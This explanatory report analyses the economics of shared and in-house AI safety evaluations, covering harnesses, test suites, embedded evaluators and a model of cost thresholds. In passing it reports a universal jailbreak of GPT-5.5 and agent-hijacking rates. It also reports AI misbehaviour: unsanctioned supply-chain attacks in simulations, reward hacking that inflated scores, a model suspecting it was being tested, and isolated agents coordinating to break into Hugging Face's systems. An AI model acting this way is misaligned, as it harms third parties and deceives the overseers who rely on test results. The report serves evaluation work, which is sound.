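# The economics of shared and in-house AI safety testing

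## What is tested, who tests it and what can be shared

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards can stop it from doing. The companies that develop the most capable models, often called frontier models, run evaluations to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. Government institutes and independent organisations also run them. Any of these parties can build its own tests and tools or use shared ones, and the right choice may differ between parts of a test.

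### What evaluators look for

Most safety evaluations concern one of three things. The first is the harm a model could help a person cause. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes chemical, biological and cyber misuse here because harm in those fields could be especially large. The second is whether filters, monitors and other safeguards keep users away from dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that drew forbidden cyber content out of the model across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. The third is how a model behaves as an agent, taking many steps with nobody approving each one. According to the institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, it found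 in September 2026 that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than its predecessors. These attacks tamper with software that other people's systems depend on.

These aims call for different designs. A tester measuring capability switches the safeguards off and tries to get the model's best performance, while one measuring safeguards leaves them on and attacks them. Conduct is harder to test because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. OpenAI's playbook leaves open how outsiders should test it. Formats also vary, from question sets graded by software to long agent tasks and sessions in which specialists probe a model by hand.

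### One evaluation, layer by layer

In 2026 the AI Security Institute set out to learn whether a model could break into a reasonably secure company network without human help. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulated attack on a network, but that network was small and weakly defended. The institute therefore built harder simulations in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the hardest simulation in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 runs, the quickest lasting 5 hours 18 minutes, and that no security team was watching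 the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The result therefore applies to a simulated network with security controls but nobody watching it, and doesn't establish what a member of the public could do with the released product.

A result like this depends on several layers of work, each with some versions that are private to one organisation and others that many use.

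The test items are the tasks themselves. The AI Security Institute describes a cyber range as a simulated network of machines, services and vulnerabilities that experts arrange into a chain of attacks. Zero Energy is a cyber range, although its builders planted no attack route on purpose. OpenAI has its own in-house cyber ranges. Inspect Evals is a shared collection of dozens of evaluations, which the institute opened to everyone in November 2024. A set of items with rules for scoring them is called a test suite, or benchmark.

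To run the items, a tester needs a harness, the software that gives a model its tasks, runs its actions, and records and scores the results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, used its own harness, Vivaria, for its time-horizon tests, which estimate the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. It later moved the tests to Inspect, a harness that the AI Security Institute wrote for its own work and released openly in April 2024. Switching took work. OpenAI's playbook notes that METR reported the move and re-evaluated models under the new setup, so that readers could tell improvements in the models from effects of the new harness.

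The scaffold, which OpenAI and some other organisations call the harness, is the prompts, tools and control code that let a model act as an agent. Improving it is a large part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's cyber ranges when the scaffold used compaction, which preserves the context that matters as a run grows longer. A tester whose scaffold lacked compaction would have underrated the model. OpenAI's tuning for its own ranges is in-house elicitation, but the company also shares a scaffold, Codex. Anyone can run its open-source command-line version, and OpenAI asks outside evaluators to use Codex for at least a baseline test of its models.

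The next layer is model access and computing power. Outsiders can see a developer's unreleased models and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) only by agreement. In April 2024, the UK and US institutes agreed to share model access and test models jointly. Computing power matters because agents do better with more of it. According to OpenAI, performance improved by up to 59% when the UK institute raised the budget on its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and it was still improving at the top budget. A score from such a test is therefore a lower bound on ability.

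Recorded results include the model's score and transcripts of what it did, and the transcripts can show that the score is wrong. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a shortcut in the task or the scoring. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Developers keep most such records in-house. Finished findings are easier to share. For example, the British and American government testers published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

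The Zero Energy score did not depend on interpretability tools, the software and trained components for examining what happens inside a model, because a tester can see whether the network fell. These tools matter more when a model's behaviour could mislead testers. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to hide its ability. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison runs. Written reasoning may also be incomplete, which is one reason to examine what happens inside the model. The clearest recent case of private use is OpenAI's hiring of Goodfire, an interpretability company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that Goodfire researchers will examine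 OpenAI's models with Goodfire's platform, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. By contrast, anyone can use Gemma Scope, a set of trained components that Google DeepMind released in 2024 for looking inside its Gemma 2 models.

All of these layers need expert staff, whose time is harder to share because a person can do only so much work in a week. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of frontier developers, describes internal teams that carry out each company's risk assessments. It also states that people who combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity "remain scarce". One response is for several clients to use the same specialists. The Decoder reported that the security firm Irregular helped the UK institute build the advanced tasks in its suite of 95 shorter cyber challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*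 gives results from the firm's own three suites.

### Four ways to organise the work

Under in-house testing, a developer designs and runs tests on its own models to inform its own decisions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this usually has two stages. Internal teams first check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help with making a biological weapon. If it has, they apply protections and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The staff know the system well and can test it at any point in training, but people outside the company have to rely on the company's own account of the results.

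Developers can instead each run a shared suite themselves. This saves them from duplicating the work of writing test items, but shared items alone do not make scores comparable. OpenAI notes that switching the scaffold to Anthropic's Claude Code changed measured performance on CORE-Bench, a public benchmark for agents. If two developers ran that suite with different scaffolds, their scores would reflect differences between the scaffolds as well as the models. For a controlled comparison, OpenAI recommends fixing the tasks, scoring and budget, and using either one scaffold for all models or a standard set chosen in advance.

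A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its tests. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes evaluators who check a developer's own work, perhaps by re-running its tests, from those who use their own methods and those who supply knowledge the developer lacks. Repeating a developer's test can catch a scoring error but will probably miss the same risks as the original. A different test may find a risk that nobody at the developer thought to look for. Developers have also tested each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 using their own safety tests. Anthropic's reason, as quoted by VentureBeat, was that no single team "can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone."

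Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). By then the developer's staff may have been using the model for a long time, and some of the worst failures could occur during that internal use. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model, and testing the model alone cannot show this. Apollo has a stake in the argument because it does embedded work itself, but that does not affect the validity of either point.

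An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator that works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for a METR team in October 2026. In November OpenAI began a first phase of embedded assessments with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking at training, evaluations and internal use, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's in-house alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.

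How much access these evaluators have is in dispute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but also finds that the terms fall short of the pledge. The records and models an evaluator may examine are a safer guide to an embedded arrangement than its name.

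### Some economics

The work described above has both fixed and running costs. A party pays a fixed cost once, however often it uses the result. Designing Zero Energy and building the simulated network are fixed costs. Running costs recur with each use, and include the computing power for another 12 runs and the hours of the people who read the transcripts. The institute has already used Zero Energy on three OpenAI models and expects to test models from other developers. Each further model reduces the fixed cost per model, but the running cost per model does not fall in the same way.

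Sharing is attractive when many parties can use something at once without leaving less for the others. Software can be shared this way, and METR uses Inspect without limiting the institute's use of it. But when one party uses a week of an expert's time or an hour on a computing cluster, that time is unavailable to the others. Test items fall in between, because any number of testers can copy them but a test can lose its value as developers grow used to it.

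In economics, a public good is one that many users can share at once and that nobody can keep others from using. Inspect is close to a public good because anyone may download it. Many users can also share a club good at once, but its owners can exclude those who do not pay. If five developers paid for a cyber range and kept it on a server that only they could reach, the range would be a club good. Publishing its full design and code would make it something like a public good.

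The distinction matters because of free-riding, which means using something without helping to pay for it. A developer that expects a good public test suite to appear anyway has a reason to let someone else pay for it. If every developer reasons this way, nobody builds the suite, even though it would have been worth more to them collectively than it cost. A club can exclude free-riders, but it also excludes small developers and university groups that would have used the suite at no extra cost to anyone.

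### What each party wants from a test

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation as shared measurement infrastructure that developers, customers, funders and regulators all rely on. These groups do not all want the same measurement, and the developer, the regulator and the evaluator have to decide what to build or share.

The developer needs to make a sound internal decision about whether to release a model, hold it back or strengthen its safeguards. The best test for this is usually the one that elicits the most capability from that particular model, with a scaffold made for it and the company's own thresholds. It matters little whether a rival could repeat the test on its own model.

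Dave and colleagues point out that regulators cannot observe a model's capabilities directly and instead act on leaderboards, technical reports, audits and news of incidents. To compare developers, they need results from common tasks run under common rules. This can conflict with what a developer wants, because a standard scaffold may leave out a feature that its model needs to show its full ability. A regulator that relied only on the standard score could rank models fairly but underestimate how dangerous they all are.

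An evaluator offers findings that people without access have reason to believe. Anthropic's requirements for evaluators include expertise and independence, which means holding no equity in the company they assess. Credibility also depends on what the evaluator may publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Apollo negotiated similar terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Readers of such reports cannot check most of the evidence, but they can see where they are relying on the evaluator's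 judgement.

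## What an evaluation costs and when sharing saves money

An evaluation has three main costs. The first is building the test, which includes writing and checking the items, measuring how well people do on them and keeping them secure. The second is adapting the test to a developer's own models and software, and the third is running it each time it is used. Sharing spreads the building cost over several developers and leaves the cost of each run about the same, but each developer has to do adaptation work that it would have avoided by designing the test around its own systems.

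### Building a test

Some evaluations are expensive before any engineering starts. EquiStamp, a third-party evaluator, was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, its chief executive, Chris Canal, explained that to build the test responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws on a market where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million. One frontier developer told Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead. That would avoid the purchase, but the test could then involve software that other people are using.

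Scoring rules also take expert work. In PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark, an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Its rubrics contain 8,316 criteria, or more than 400 per paper, according to the Hugging Face article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The article is from the EvalEval Coalition, which runs a shared collection of evaluation results. Benchmark builders also have to check their tasks. In the original version of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

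To interpret a score, testers often need a human baseline, a record of how well people do on the same tasks. The baseline for METR's RE-Bench, which tests research engineering, comes from 71 attempts by experts at seven tasks, with a limit of eight hours per attempt. If every attempt took the full eight hours, the experts worked 568 hours, which would cost about $85,000 at an illustrative $150 an hour. Hugging Face estimates that the GPU time for an AI agent to go through the suite once costs only $140 to $840. Baselines are good candidates for sharing because testers can compare every later model with the same human attempts, as long as the tasks and conditions do not change.

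Security costs continue for as long as the test is in use. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models and spent a large amount of credit. Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, reports that METR was not paying for the usage. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident revealed sensitive information, but it regarded both as near-misses and increased its spending on security. A shared test held by one organisation could need less protection in total than five in-house tests. If all five developers keep a copy, there are still five places to protect, and a leak from any one affects every developer.

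### The supply of test writers

Building costs may rise over time because few people can write the hardest items. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) formalizes this problem. An item that all leading AI models pass, or all fail, does not help to tell them apart. In the paper's framework, an item separates AI models best when its difficulty, θ, equals the capability of the best ones, c. If C(θ) is the lowest cost of producing an item of difficulty θ, a useful new item costs about C(c), so keeping a test useful costs more as AI models improve.

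Esposito and Zhang also assume that C rises faster as items get harder (C′ > 0 and C″ > 0). For example, if items of difficulty 1, 2 and 3 cost $1,000, $4,000 and $9,000 to write, the first step up in difficulty adds $3,000 and the second adds $5,000. The reasoning is that many people can write ordinary questions, but few can write one that a frontier model gets wrong and also establish the correct answer, so hiring more ordinary question writers does not help.

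The acceleration is an assumption of the model, so the model is not evidence for it. Esposito and Zhang do report a pay premium for evaluation work that requires a lot of judgement and is hard to reduce to rules, using data on more than a thousand credentialed professionals from the labour platform micro1. This premium supports the claim that harder items cost more, but it does not show how quickly the cost rises with difficulty.

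AI models have not yet relieved the shortage. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the same work, METR found that models were better at coding than at tasks requiring judgement. AI may therefore reduce the cost of the software around a test before it reduces the cost of the test's items.

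### Adapting a test to one developer's systems

To adapt a test, staff first connect it to the developer's harness and give the model a suitable scaffold. They then have to work out whether a low score reflects the model or a fault in the setup. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public project that runs agents through standard benchmarks, errors in the test environment affected about 40% of runs on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench. In almost every run on CORE-Bench and SciCode, a science benchmark, the agent failed at least once when trying to use a tool.

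The choice of scaffold also affects the cost of later runs. Hugging Face describes a $22,000 comparison by Exgentic in which costs on identical tasks varied by a factor of 33 between agent configurations, mainly because of the scaffold. Paying more does not reliably produce a better score. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of scaffold and model cost $1,577 and succeeded on 40% of tasks, while another cost $171 and succeeded on 42%. A developer that carelessly adapts a shared test could lose much of what it saved by not building its own, especially if it runs the test often.

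### Running a test

HAL spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. That averages about $1.84 per run, or $494 per model-benchmark pair, but costs vary widely. Hugging Face separates its figures into static tests, in which a model answers fixed questions, agent tests, and tests that require training a new model.

| Kind of test | Example of one evaluation | Cost | Possible reduction without changing the rankings much |
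|---|---|---|---|
| Static | One language model on HELM's 42 sets of tasks (2022) | $85 to $10,926 in API charges | 100 to 200 times |
| Agent | One agent on the GAIA benchmark | $7.80 to $2,829 | 2 to 3.5 times |
| Training-based | One new model design on The Well's 16 scientific datasets | About $2,400 | Almost none |

Static tests are easy to shorten because a small share of the questions often accounts for most of the difference between models. Researchers cut MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Agent tests are harder to shorten because they have fewer tasks, and each task is a long series of actions whose outcome can vary between attempts. The best available method keeps the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts passed. Little can be cut from training-based tests because the training is itself the test. Testing a new model design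 on The Well means training it for 12 hours on each of 16 datasets at five different settings, a total of 960 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

A shorter test that ranks models correctly may still be a poor safety test. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know if it can do something dangerous, which can't be determined from its rank among other models. Keeping only tasks of medium difficulty removes those that few agents have ever passed, which may be the ones closest to the danger threshold. Savings on agent safety tests will therefore probably be smaller than those in the table.

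Repeated runs raise costs. On τ-bench, performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent has to succeed eight times in a row. Repeating HAL's whole programme eight times would cost about $320,000. Even if HAL shortened every benchmark by the full 2 to 3.5 times, eight repeats would cost roughly $91,000 to $160,000, more than twice the price of a single pass at full length. Safety testers have particular reasons to pay for repeats, because a safeguard that works on one attempt may fail on the next, and a model that fails to carry out an attack seven times may succeed on the eighth.

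Reading the records can cost far more than producing them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts the EvalEval article, during a safety test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the investigators spent six days on site at OpenAI and found that about 700 agents meant to work in isolation had communicated and coordinated.

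Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the investigators used an estimated $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, ten times the cost of HAL's 21,730 runs. If all three people worked on all six days, that is about $22,000 of model usage per person per day, excluding salaries. The investigators warned that relying on AI in this way could weaken their investigation. A shared test would not have avoided this expense, because they were examining one specific incident.

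Besides money, evaluators can be short of time and access to the model. Evaluators told Axios that they sometimes had days rather than weeks to study a model before release. They often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and a cap on its use stopped them from running large evaluations. A ready-made shared test can save preparation time, but it cannot raise the cap. If several evaluators run the same test through the same connection, each run uses part of the allowance to learn much the same thing.

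### The number of developers needed

These costs make it possible to calculate how many developers must take part before sharing is cheaper. Let B be what one developer pays to build an in-house test that fits its own systems. Let S be the cost of building a shared test once, and A the cost to each developer of adapting it. Each developer also pays R to run whichever test it uses. If N developers build separately, they spend N(B + R) altogether. If they share, they spend S + N(A + R). Sharing is cheaper when

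N(B + R) > S + N(A + R).

The running costs are the same on both sides and cancel. Rearranging what remains gives

N > S / (B − A).

This holds only if adapting the shared test (A) costs a developer less than building its own (B). Otherwise, sharing never saves money, no matter how many developers join.

Suppose an in-house test costs $1.0 million, a shared test costs $2.5 million to build, and adapting the shared test costs each developer $0.3 million. The shared test costs more to build because it has to work with several developers' software and meet all of their security requirements. Each developer that uses it saves $0.7 million before the cost of building it is counted. Dividing 2.5 by 0.7 gives about 3.6, so sharing saves money only with at least four developers. Three developers would spend $3.0 million on their own tests and $3.4 million on a shared one, while four would spend $4.0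 million separately and $3.7 million together.

The calculation so far leaves out each test's useful life, which is how long it can still tell models apart and measure what its builders intended. A shared test may have a shorter useful life, partly because more developers grow used to it. Suppose the in-house test lasts two years and the shared one lasts one, and developers have to adapt each new version from the beginning. Over two years, an in-house test still costs each developer $1.0 million. The shared test costs $5.0 million to build twice, plus $0.6 million per developer for adaptation, which is $0.4 million less than each would spend in-house. Dividing 5.0 by 0.4 gives 12.5, so the threshold rises from four developers to 13.

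To apply this to other cases, divide each cost by the life of the test it belongs to. If the in-house test lasts L years and the shared test lasts M years, sharing is cheaper when

N > (S/M) / (B/L − A/M).

The table below varies the assumptions about the shared test. The in-house test always costs $1.0 million and lasts two years. All dollar amounts are illustrative.

| Life of shared test | Cost to build each version | Cost to each developer of adapting it | Developers needed |
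|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $2.5 million | $0.3 million | 4 |
| 1 year | $2.5 million | $0.3 million, for the first version only | 8 |
| 1 year | $2.5 million | $0.3 million for every version | 13 |
| 1 year | $1.5 million | $0.3 million for every version | 8 |
| 1 year | $2.5 million | $0.1 million for every version | 7 |
| 1 year | $2.5 million | $0.5 million for every version | No number is enough |

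The shorter life alone raises the threshold from four to eight, and repeated adaptation accounts for the rest of the increase. Adaptation has a large effect because every developer pays for it with every new version. Keeping the same software interface across versions, so that developers can reuse their earlier work, may improve the economics of a shared test more than finding cheaper ways to write items.

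Whether a threshold is realistic depends on how many organisations would otherwise build the test. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in its pilot assessments of frontier risk. A group of that size could conceivably supply four participants, but not 13. Government institutes also count towards N if they would have built similar tests themselves. A university group that would not have built a test does not count, although it may benefit a great deal from using the shared one.

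A shortage of expert writers would make sharing more attractive. Suppose the shortage doubles the cost of building both tests but leaves adaptation, which is mostly engineering, at $0.3 million. The threshold at which sharing saves money then falls from four developers to three when both tests last two years, and from 13 to eight when the shared test lasts only one. The effect would be stronger if coding agents also made adaptation cheaper.

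Cancelling the running costs also assumes that the two tests cost the same to run, which may not be true for a developer that tests many checkpoints. Pythia, a family of open models, includes 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, or 2,464 in all, and evaluating every checkpoint can cost more than the original training. If a shared test cost $2,000 more per run than an in-house one and each developer ran it 50 times, each would pay $100,000 more. In the two-year illustrative case, that would raise the threshold from four to five.

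More importantly, the formula compares costs on the assumption that the two tests are equally informative. If a shared test misses a dangerous ability that an in-house test would have found, the money saved could be too little to justify the miss. A shared test could also find more than an in-house one, since a group of developers may be able to afford experts whom none of them would hire alone.

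### Sharing results as well as tests

Testing is duplicated when several parties test the same model, but not when developers each test their own, because one developer's run cannot replace another's. In an example from Hugging Face, a developer pays for a HAL sweep, an academic group repeats part of it, an audit organisation tests the versions it cares about, and a journalist checks the leaderboard. If each ran the full $40,000 sweep, they would spend $160,000 in total. Using the same free benchmarks and harness would not reduce that total, because each would still pay for its own computing. If the developer shared its results and the others relied on them, the group would save $120,000.

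The four parties could also get better evidence from the duplication. If each ran the sweep twice and they pooled the results, they would have eight repeats for $320,000 in total, or $80,000 per party. If each party ran all eight repeats itself, the total would be $1.28 million. Pooling only works if they use the same models, scaffolds and settings, and share the record of each run as well as the final score, preferably in a common format.

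Hugging Face claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. This is plausible for training-based tests, which nobody has found a general way to shorten. It is less convincing for agent tests, because using a result twice halves the cost per use, while the existing shortening method already cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Testers can also combine the two approaches by shortening a test and sharing its results.

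METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff (METR, 2026). METR had access to the model for 10 business days and ran a small number of tests to complement this material. Repeating all 212 benchmarks would have been a poor use of such a short period. The drawback is that METR's conclusions depended largely on evidence from the company whose model it was assessing. An evaluator in this position can avoid most of the cost of repeating the benchmarks and still guard against errors by re-running a sample, without telling the developer in advance which ones it will pick.

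### Which figures are known

Running costs are the best documented part of the calculation because HAL and other projects have published what they spent. But these figures go out of date quickly, since many come from models such as o1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and newer models have different prices and can work on a task for much longer. The price of unpublished software flaws comes from one evaluator's account of the market, and the $400,000 for the Hugging Face investigation is an estimate.

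The values of B, S and A in the example are guesses. A developer can use its own records to calculate B from the staff time and purchases that went into its last in-house test, and A from the time its engineers spent getting an outside test to work. For S, it needs a quote from whoever would build the shared test.

Useful life is the hardest input to know beforehand, but a group can calculate how long a shared test would need to last to save money. With the illustrative costs and five developers, separate tests cost $5.0 million every two years, or $2.5 million a year. Each version of the shared test costs $4.0 million, including adaptation by all five, so it has to last more than 1.6 years, or about 19 months. Esposito and Zhang note that models reached superhuman performance on SuperGLUE, an earlier language benchmark, within 18 months of its introduction. A shared safety test with the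 same useful life would cost slightly more than separate tests.

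## Which parts to share and which to keep in-house

A developer can share some layers of a test and keep the others in-house, although the calculation above treats a test as a single item that a developer either shares or builds alone. A common format for recording results is easy to share because it takes little work to adopt and reveals little about the company. A test of one company's training process is hard to share because it may make no sense anywhere else. Harnesses, test items and elicitation fall in between.

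### Result formats

Testers publish results in papers, leaderboards, blog posts and log files, and often leave out how they obtained them. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format to fix this. Each record is a file stating who ran the test, which model they tested, what settings they used and how they calculated the score. An optional second file holds every prompt and answer. Software converts logs from three popular harnesses, including Inspect, so their users do not have to reformat logs by hand. In May 2026 the project's public database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from sources that used 31 formats.

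The main gain from shared records is comparability. Published MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, include both 63.7 and 48.8 because the tests were run with different harnesses. The database keeps both scores and records how each was produced. Shared records also help testers find faults. Batzner and colleagues re-ran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared each answer with the one in the official results. On one benchmark, Pythia's official answers were empty and scored zero, but the model did produce answers in the re-run. Someone who saw only the official score would have concluded that the model was weak.

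Developers give up little by using the format, because they can still design their tests as they like. Its weakness is missing information. The format has few required fields, to accommodate old and partial results, and 98% of the results in the database do not identify the platform on which the model ran.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a reporting tool that draws on the same database and shows readers what is missing. The paper found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to run the test again. For the 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers filled in none of these settings and outsiders filled in 16.6%. Several organisations had reported the same measurement in 181 cases, and their results differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of them. The threshold does not account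 for chance variation, so some of these differences may be noise.

Even a well-documented score may not be enough to check a published claim. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) tried to reconstruct a past claim for each of 124 evaluations from Inspect Evals, using the evidence attached to each evaluation, and succeeded for only 14. The code was often available, but the original outputs or the graders' decisions were not, and a new run would produce new evidence instead of recovering the old.

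Readers who have the individual outcomes of a test can tell which conclusions depend on how those outcomes are counted. AgentDojo, for example, measures how often attackers can hijack an agent. Under the published counting rule, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against GPT-4o-mini. Under another documented rule, the same outcomes gave rates of 32.0% and 19.7%, which reverses the order. Claude 3.5 ranked safest under both. For safety tests, however, the individual outcomes may include working attacks or dangerous instructions. A developer could publish its scores, settings and counting rule, and share the individual records only with testers it trusts.

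### Harnesses

A shared harness saves each team from building the same software. Apollo Research gave up its own evaluation framework after trying Inspect for three months. The AI Security Institute quotes Apollo as saying that Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". These included secure sandboxes, which are closed environments where an agent can run code without affecting anything outside. METR has built its own cloud platform on top of Inspect and contributes code to it. Other government institutes also use Inspect, and more than 240 people have contributed to it.

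AISI has also published an Engineering Playbook about the systems around the harness, which isolate untrusted code, record calls to model providers, control spending and host very large open models. AISI says every team that attempts serious evaluation builds much of this from scratch. Small developers probably gain the most, since they can adopt one part without the rest.

Users of shared tests also pool their debugging. In Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal from autumn 2025, an AISI engineer says that bug reports from users of the test collection guided the development of Inspect itself.

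A developer gives up little secrecy by using a shared harness, because it can run the open software on its own machines with private tasks. It can lose more in fit and speed, as METR's move to Inspect showed. A common harness and its tests also rely on other people's software, which can change without warning. The appeal on Manifund mentions evaluations that stopped working when a Hugging Face software package moved to version 4.0.0. Other evaluations can start to behave differently without anyone noticing, which is more dangerous than a crash. A developer with unusual training systems may reasonably keep its own harness for tests that run throughout training, and use Inspect for results it wants others to be able to repeat.

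### Test items

Test items can be shared as a collection that many people contribute to or as a fixed suite that one body runs. Inspect Evals is the largest such collection. It grew from more than 70 evaluations in mid-2025 to more than 120 by May 2026. Its users include AISI, METR, RAND (a research organisation) and CAISI (the US government's testing centre). CAISI based its version of the cybersecurity test Cybench on the Inspect Evals version.

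Most of these tests began as research code not written for high-stakes use. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, explain how the maintainers organised volunteers into five-week groups to rewrite published tests for Inspect and then check that scores came within 5% of the original results. Larger differences were fairly common, because the original researchers had not published all their settings. When a full test was too expensive to run, contributors used a random sample, limited to $100 or 10% to 20% of the data, which could miss rare faults.

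Upkeep became a problem as the collection grew. For September to November 2025, the maintainers asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff. They received a £53,000 contract, enough for 1.2 staff, and expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering hours they considered the bare minimum. They then raised $50,000 from donors, which they had said would bring the budget to £90,000 and cover all three positions. That budget is about £1,000 for each of the roughly 90 evaluations over three months, although part of the money paid for new tests. Maintaining a test is cheap compared with building one, but the cost recurs for as long as anyone uses the collection.

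Sharing tests saves less when they are poorly maintained. Eight staff members at AISI and CAISI gave the maintainers detailed feedback in September 2025. According to Manifund, users did not trust some of the tests and duplicated effort by running their own checks. The problems included badly configured tools and undetected reward hacking.

In May 2026 Inspect Evals stopped accepting new test code. Its *About the Register* says that maintaining quality and compatibility in a single package was "not sustainable". Contributors now host new tests themselves and submit a listing, and most quality checks inform users without blocking a test. By November 2026 a non-profit called Generality Labs was maintaining the collection and accepting code changes only from approved contributors, according to AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Other users can still report faults and upload logs. The new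 arrangement makes tests easier to list but leaves more of the checking to their users. For tests that inform release decisions, developers would probably do better to maintain a few together than to rely on a long list.

AILuminate is a fixed test suite run by MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) presents version 1.0 as the first comprehensive industry-standard benchmark for the risk and reliability of AI products. It covers English and French, with Chinese and Hindi in development. A group of AI models tuned for the task grades the answers, and MLCommons publishes an overall grade and a grade for each type of hazard. A customer or small developer can use these grades without hiring experts to write prompts.

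A draft extension tests how well systems resist jailbreaks. According to MLCommons, 35 of 39 text models received lower grades under attack, and safety scores fell by an average of 19.8%. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* does not name the systems and reports that none earned the top grade of Excellent. MLCommons ran the test itself on publicly available systems, so the count of 39 reflects market coverage rather than how many developers rely on the benchmark. The benchmark could reach wider use through ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* says that the benchmark's design aligns with that standard.

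### Shared errors

When developers share a test, they also share its faults. On the original τ-bench airline tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%, so it would have ranked above an agent that tried to help customers and passed 35%. Two companies using that version could not have found the fault by comparing their results, because the fault would have affected both sets. A simple precaution is to run an agent that does nothing before testing real ones.

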